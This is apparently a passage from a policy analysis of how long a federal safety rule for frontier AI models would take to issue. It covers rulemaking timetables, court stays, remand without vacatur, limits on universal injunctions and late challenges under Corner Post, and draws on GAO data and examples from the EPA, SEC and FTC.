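Large safety rules often take years to issue. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that OSHA took more than seven years on average to issue 58 significant standards between 1981 and 2010. The fastest took 15 months and the slowest 19 years. A 2009 GAO report on 16 rules from four agencies found that they took about four years on average. Judicial review explains only part of the delay, because changing priorities, staff departures and industry lobbying also slow rules down. But OSHA officials and outside experts told GAO that the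 need to prepare for a lawsuit was one reason the agency did so much research.

### A timetable for the example rule

The table estimates how long the example rule would take if Congress had already passed the necessary statute. The fast schedule assumes that the agency has trained testers, access to developers' data and strong support from the White House.

| Stage | Fast | More typical |
|---|---|---|
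| Collect evidence and draft the proposal | 6 months | 15 months |
| OIRA review of the proposal | 1 month | 2.5 months |
| Public comments | 1 month | 2 months |
| Answer comments, repeat tests and revise | 4 months | 12 months |
| OIRA review of the final rule | 1 month | 2.5 months |
| Wait before a major rule takes effect | 2 months | 2 months |
| Total | 15 months | 36 months |

A lawsuit would add more time. The D.C. Circuit struck down the SEC's shareholder rule and the window-cord rule about ten months after publication, and the Eighth Circuit ruled on the FTC's subscription rule in about eight months. All three cases started in an appeals court. A case that began in a district court could easily take twice as long, and Supreme Court review might add another year.

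Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, according to its announcements. If a developer released a new top model every five months, it would release three during the fast rulemaking schedule and about seven during the typical one. Most of that time would go into writing, reviewing and answering comments rather than testing models.

On the typical schedule, a rule the agency started in January 2027 would take effect in January 2030, a year after the next presidential inauguration. A new administration could abandon an unfinished proposal far more easily than it could repeal a final rule. An agency that wanted its rule to last would therefore have good reason to start with a narrower version, perhaps covering only hacking tests, that it could finish by mid-2028.

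### Stays before judgment

Section 705 of the APA lets a court postpone a published rule's effective date while it considers a challenge. Judges consider whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm without a delay, and how a delay would affect other people and the public interest. Lost revenue is not usually irreparable, because a court can order repayment. But courts cannot award damages under the APA, so a developer losing $500 million a month would argue that it could never recover the money.

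Two EPA rules show how much can depend on this early decision. In February 2016 the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to suspend the Clean Power Plan before any court had ruled on whether it was lawful, and the plan never took effect. No court suspended the EPA's limits on mercury from power plants, and the agency got most of the pollution controls it wanted even though it lost *Michigan v. EPA* in June 2015. By then, most plants had already complied or were close to it.

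A stay of the example rule could be just as decisive in developers' favor, because a developer could publish a model's weights while the rule is on hold. The agency should make this point when it opposes a stay. It could also suggest a compromise that lets developers offer models through their own websites but not publish the weights until the court has ruled.

### Vacatur or another chance

When an agency loses, the court normally vacates the rule. Sometimes it sends the rule back to the agency for more work but leaves it in force meanwhile (remand without vacatur). Under the D.C. Circuit's 1993 *Allied-Signal* decision, judges consider how serious the error is, including whether the agency could probably correct it, and how disruptive vacatur would be. The mercury rule stayed in force this way while the EPA considered costs.

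Suppose the agency behind the example rule had good evidence for its hacking test but had not explained the pass mark. A court might leave the rule in place while the agency wrote a better explanation. The court would have no reason to do so if the statute gave the agency no power over models, because the agency could not fix that with more work. A court can also strike down one part of a rule and keep the rest if the remaining parts make sense alone and the agency would have adopted them without the part struck down.

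Critics of remand without vacatur point out that section 706 tells courts to "set aside" unlawful action. The remedy also leaves companies obeying a rule that the agency hasn't justified and may not hurry to justify. A judge can reduce the delay by setting a deadline.

### Who benefits from a ruling

In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that federal courts probably lack the power to issue universal injunctions, which stop the government from applying a policy to anyone. Three district judges had used them to block President Trump's order limiting birthright citizenship. An injunction may now be no broader than needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief.

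The ruling affects challenges to federal rules less than it might seem, because the justices expressly left open whether the APA lets courts vacate a rule for everyone. Courts have long read the APA's phrase "set aside" to allow this. Justice Kavanaugh has defended the practice, but Justice Gorsuch has questioned it and the government has argued against it.

Even if the Court limited vacatur to the plaintiffs, the leading developers would lose little. There are only a few of them, and each could afford to sue. Each would also have a strong incentive to sue, because a company that won an exemption could release its models while its rivals waited for tests. This limit would hurt small developers and customers much more. It could also leave the agency enforcing its rule only against companies that could not afford to challenge it.

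A rule that survives its first lawsuit may still be struck down, since *Corner Post* can let new companies challenge it years later. Justice Jackson warned in her dissent of a "tsunami of lawsuits" against agencies. In August 2025, a federal judge in North Dakota ruled in the same case that the Federal Reserve's 2011 limit on debit-card fees was unlawful, but suspended the ruling during an appeal.

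A court hearing a late challenge to the example rule would normally judge it on the original record, so in 2040 a new company might be arguing over whether tests of models from 2029 justified the threshold. Congress can prevent such late challenges by requiring all challenges within, say, 60 days of publication, as some environmental statutes do. A company founded after the deadline would usually have to petition for a change or wait to contest the rule in an enforcement case.

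### Catching weak rules or deterring sound ones

The record supports two opposite views of judicial review. On the first, an agency that loses has usually done poor work, and the threat of losing makes other agencies more careful. Masur and Posner argue in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Judicial Role* that courts were right to reject the SEC's analysis of its shareholder rule and the EPA's analysis of its asbestos ban, because both were seriously defective. Administrative law scholars criticize these two decisions more than any others. Cecot and Viscusi found that judges handled the economics well and sometimes caught errors that the White House had missed.

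Shapiro and Murphy, in *Arbitrariness Review Made Reasonable*, instead blame arbitrariness review for most of the burdens that courts have added to rulemaking. They say these burdens have obstructed efforts to protect workers and the environment and to prevent financial collapse. Miles and Sunstein conclude from their data on judges' votes that there is a strong case for reducing the influence of judges' politics, perhaps by making this review more lenient. Peter Strauss, a law professor, replied that politics will inevitably have some influence on judging, and that Miles and Sunstein were wrong to blame the legal tests for it.

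The litigation over a rule on truck drivers' hours supports both sides of the debate over judicial review. In 2004 the D.C. Circuit rejected the rule because the agency had ignored the effect on drivers' health, which Congress had told the agency to consider. The omission was serious, and the court was right to notice it. But it took more than ten years and several rounds of lawsuits before the court approved most of a later version. Congress kept the original rule in force during part of that time, which it rarely does.

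Win rates can't settle the argument, because they leave out the errors agencies corrected for fear of a lawsuit and the rules they abandoned. The voting data show that some defeats depend on who the judges are, so a loss in court doesn't prove that a rule was weak. But most judges in that study voted to uphold even decisions their side was less likely to favor, which suggests that a well-supported rule usually has a fair chance.

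For frontier models, the time lost after a defeat in court may matter more than how strictly judges review the record. An agency that has to start again could lose three years, or about seven model releases at the pace above. If the agency can correct the error, a court could remand the rule without vacating it and set a 90-day deadline, which would enforce the duty to explain with much less risk to safety. The developer would remain subject to the rule in the meantime, so a court should use that remedy only when the agency has already shown that the danger is real.
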